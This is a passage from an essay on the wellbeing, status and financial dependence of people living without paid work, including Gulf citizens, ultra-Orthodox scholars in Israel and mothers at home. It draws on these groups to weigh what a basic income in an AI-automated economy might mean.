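Many young citizens prefer to stay unemployed until a state job comes up. Suppose, for illustration, that a state job pays $60,000 a year, a private one pays $25,000, and a graduate has 30 working years ahead. She would earn $750,000 by taking the private job at once. If she waits two years, she would earn $1.68 million in a state job, or $700,000 if she fails to get one and takes the private job. Counting only money, waiting is worthwhile if her chance of a state job is above about 5%, provided her family can support her in the meantime. Well-paid state jobs can therefore cause a good deal of unemployment that is partly chosen.

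State jobs can also do lasting good outside the Gulf. Chan and colleagues describe research by Aizer and others on the Civilian Conservation Corps, which employed young American men in environmental work during the Great Depression. Taking part lengthened the men's lives by about a year and raised their lifetime earnings by 4.6%. But the jobs were temporary and most of the men went on to ordinary work, so the program is weak evidence about a lifetime on the state payroll.

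It is less clear what earns respect among Gulf citizens. Collier has heard that the men may face less expectation than most to have a job, but she was still looking for good research on them. Citizenship certainly matters, because only citizens can claim most of Qatar's welfare benefits, according to Barnett and colleagues. Any basic income needs a similar rule about who qualifies, and people who live on it would have a reason to keep the group small.

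### Full-time scholars in Israel

Many ultra-Orthodox men in Israel study religious texts full-time, first at a religious college called a yeshiva and, after marriage, at a similar institution called a kollel. They live on state subsidies, stipends from their institutions and their wives' earnings, so their households still depend on paid work. The Israel Democracy Institute's *Statistical Report on Ultra-Orthodox Society* (2025) puts employment among ultra-Orthodox men at 54%, up from 52% a decade earlier. Employment among the women is about 80%, according to the Institute's previous report.

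The number of students rose by 83% in the decade to 2024, or about 6% a year, while the ultra-Orthodox population grew by around 4% a year. The men's incomes fell sharply relative to other men's over the past decade.

Ultra-Orthodox yeshiva students in Israel could long defer military service, but the economist Eli Berman pointed out in *Sect, Subsidy, and Sacrifice* (2000) that many kept studying well after the army would no longer have drafted them, although their families were poor. He argued that study proves commitment to the community. Members rely on each other for help, so they want to keep out people who would take help without giving any, and someone who gives up years of wages to study is unlikely to be such a person.

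On this account, subsidies can lead men to study for longer. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that the community expects a man to sacrifice $150,000 and that each year of study costs him $20,000 in lost pay. He has to study for seven and a half years. If the state pays him $5,000 a year to study, each year costs him $15,000, and he has to study for ten years.

Scholars earn respect through years of difficult study, much as people do in a profession. They have a timetable, colleagues and a purpose shared with their whole community. They seem to get most of Jahoda's five benefits without a job. In Israel's official social surveys, ultra-Orthodox Jews report higher life satisfaction than other Israeli Jews, despite lower incomes. But those surveys also include women and men with jobs, and religious faith, large families and close communities could each explain the result.

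Not all of the men have freely chosen to study, either. Ynet's *One in eight Israelis is Haredi; decline in birth rates continues* describes research by the Haredi Institute for Public Affairs that partly attributes a slowdown in men's employment to conscription policy, which targeted men who had left yeshiva and received an official salary. A man who wanted a job therefore had a reason to stay enrolled, much as Marienthal's relief rules gave villagers a reason to do nothing.

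### Mothers at home

Mothers at home usually live on a partner's income, and caring for children fills much of their day. Their wellbeing depends strongly on whether they want to be at home. The psychologists Lucia Ciciolla, Alexandra Curlee and Suniya Luthar studied more than 2,000 mostly well-educated mothers. According to *To work or not to work* (2017), from Arizona State University's news service, ASU Now, they divided the mothers into four groups: those who had a job and wanted one, those who had no job and didn't want one, those who worked only because they needed the money, and those who were at home but wanted to work.

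Mothers who were where they wanted to be, whether at home or at work, did much better on many measures. Those who were at home but wanted a job did worst, worse even than mothers who worked only for the money. They felt the least fulfilled and the most empty and lonely, and reported more problems with their children. The most common reason they gave for not working was a lack of suitable childcare.

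Unhappiness may also lead a mother at home to want a job, so a single survey cannot show that wanting a job and not having one caused all of the difference. Researchers who followed American mothers of infants and toddlers partly addressed this by adjusting for earlier depression. Even then, mothers without jobs had raised levels of depression only if they wanted a job.

Gallup found more sadness, anger and depression among American mothers at home than among employed mothers, even when the mothers at home were not looking for work. This seems to contradict Ciciolla's study, but both results could be right. A mother who wants a job but has nobody to look after her children may not be looking for one, so Gallup's group of mothers who were not looking probably includes many of the women who did worst in Ciciolla's study.

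*Doing what she thinks is best* (Holmes, Erickson and Hill, 2012) found that up to 71% of mothers of young children in 1,141 families did not have their preferred work situation. That figure includes both mothers with jobs and those at home.

In Ciciolla's study, satisfaction with friendships was linked to less loneliness for most mothers, and consistently to a sense of fulfilment for mothers at home. Satisfaction with a partner was linked to little besides life satisfaction. A person at home with an income and a family may still need company from outside the house, which the women of Marienthal said they missed from the factory.

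### Does respect without a job have to come from belonging?

The ultra-Orthodox scholars do not fit Collier's explanation well. They earn respect through what they do, as she thinks people do in modern jobs, yet their community is among the most closed and conformist of these groups. Earning respect by achievement apparently doesn't keep a group open if only its own members value the achievement. If Berman is right, the community demands proof of commitment because members need each other's help, and a good income from elsewhere might reduce that need.

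Amateur pursuits are a better counterexample. A chess club ranks its members by their results and usually lets anyone join. An amateur astronomer can win respect for a discovery from people who know nothing about her family. Chess players and astronomers like these are unpaid, and neither group seems especially clannish. Collier could answer that these groups stay relaxed because most members also get standing from a job, a pension or a family. If a club were a man's only source of respect, he might care much more about who else got in and who beat him.

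Collier bases a similar point on 18th-century Scottish thinkers. Adam Smith thought that friendship became freer once people could support themselves through the market, because they no longer needed friends in order to survive. A secure basic income would preserve that freedom. Collier replies that people who rely on personal relationships for all their identity and belonging are dependent in much the same way, even if they have enough money. Ostrander's women give her reply some support, since they were rich and still could not easily step outside their circle. But many of them also depended on their husbands, so their case does not separate material dependence from dependence on others for identity and belonging.

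People with jobs can also keep to exclusive circles. The husbands of the women Ostrander studied had jobs and presumably moved in the same circle as their wives. Inherited wealth seems a more likely reason for that circle's exclusivity than the wives' lack of paid work. The table shows how each comparison could mislead.

| Group | Who stayed, left or spoke | What members inherited | The society around them |
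|---|---|---|---|
| Courtiers | Ambitious nobles came to court, and some wrote memoirs | A rank to defend | Others worked, so idleness was a mark of rank |
| Upper-class wives | Women who wanted careers may have left the circle | Money, clubs and family name | Husbands worked, so wives felt they should be useful |
| West Enders | People who wanted office careers had moved away | Family ties but little money | Richer groups ran the city's institutions |
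| Gulf citizens | People with better connections may get state jobs | Citizenship and its benefits | Migrants do most of the work |
| Ultra-Orthodox scholars | Men who dislike study can take jobs or leave | A place in the community | Wives and other taxpayers work |
| Mothers at home | Unhappy mothers may return to work | Often a good education | Many can return to a job later |

People who dislike a way of life tend to leave it, so those who remain look more content with it, and more alike, than a random group of people would. AI would put people out of work whether or not a life without jobs suited them, including ambitious, restless and solitary people.

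Inherited privilege may also have made these groups more closed than a society without jobs would be. If everyone received the same basic income, people would have less privilege to protect. But if income came mainly from shares that only some families owned, marriage and inheritance could matter as much as they did to the women Ostrander studied.

All of these groups lived alongside people who worked. A courtier's leisure gave him higher status than a merchant only because merchants didn't have the same leisure. Collier's examples are therefore better evidence about a small leisured class, which AI might create first, than about a whole population without jobs. She is cautious about them herself and writes that she will be relieved if a more clannish society is the worst problem AI causes.

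### Depending on whoever pays

Louis XIV's courtiers became dependent on him through their own spending. Saint-Simon says the king made costly clothes, feasts and gambling fashionable partly so that nobles would live beyond their means and need his money. A noble who had to ask the king for an income could not risk staying away from court or displeasing him.

Wives without their own income can have a similar problem. Chan and colleagues cite research in which financial independence helped women leave unhappy marriages but did not make satisfied women more likely to divorce. So some dependent wives stay only because they cannot afford to leave. When couples divorce after age 50, women's standard of living falls by 45% on average and men's by 21%, partly because many of the women gave up paid work to raise children. Dependence can hurt men too. Husbands who rely entirely on their wives' income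 are more distressed than those who earn about as much as their wives, although the expectation that men should work may explain some of the distress.

Gulf citizens saw the risk of depending on state payments when oil prices crashed in 2014. Governments tried to move citizens into private jobs, but many wanted higher wages than private employers would pay, and some lacked the skills. Several governments also cut subsidies on necessities, and the authorities often responded to protests with repression and tighter limits on civic life. Workers can resist a wage cut by striking, because employers lose money until they settle, but people who live on state payments have no work to withhold.

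These governments are not democracies. Voters elsewhere could remove a government that cut their income, but democratic support for such payments can also weaken. Ultra-Orthodox Jews already make up about 14.3% of Israel's population, according to The Jerusalem Post, and Tercatin, in *There is a need for a new, equitable social contract*, reports a projection of almost one in four by 2050. If the men's employment does not rise, other Israelis will have to support many more scholars, and they are already arguing about military exemptions. In an automated society, machines could do the extra work needed to support people without jobs, but the owners of the machines might still resent paying.

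Depending on someone else for income seems more dangerous when the payer can single people out and when those people couldn't manage without the payments. Louis XIV could cut off one noble and reward another. Nobody has to please an official to get a basic income, so in that respect it is safer than a state job or a husband's allowance. But a government could still cut it for everyone. A wife can sometimes leave and find work, and a Gulf citizen can take a worse-paid private job. If Barnett's forecast is right and human wages fall below what a person needs to live on, people who lost their basic income could not support themselves by working.

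Owning assets would give people some protection. Barnett and colleagues expect economic growth to be so fast that even a small holding of shares or property will probably pay for a comfortable retirement. They admit that people who own almost nothing beforehand could be left in misery or even starve, though they expect rich democracies to support them. The people with the fewest assets, including many young people who had never found a first job, would therefore depend most on the government's goodwill.
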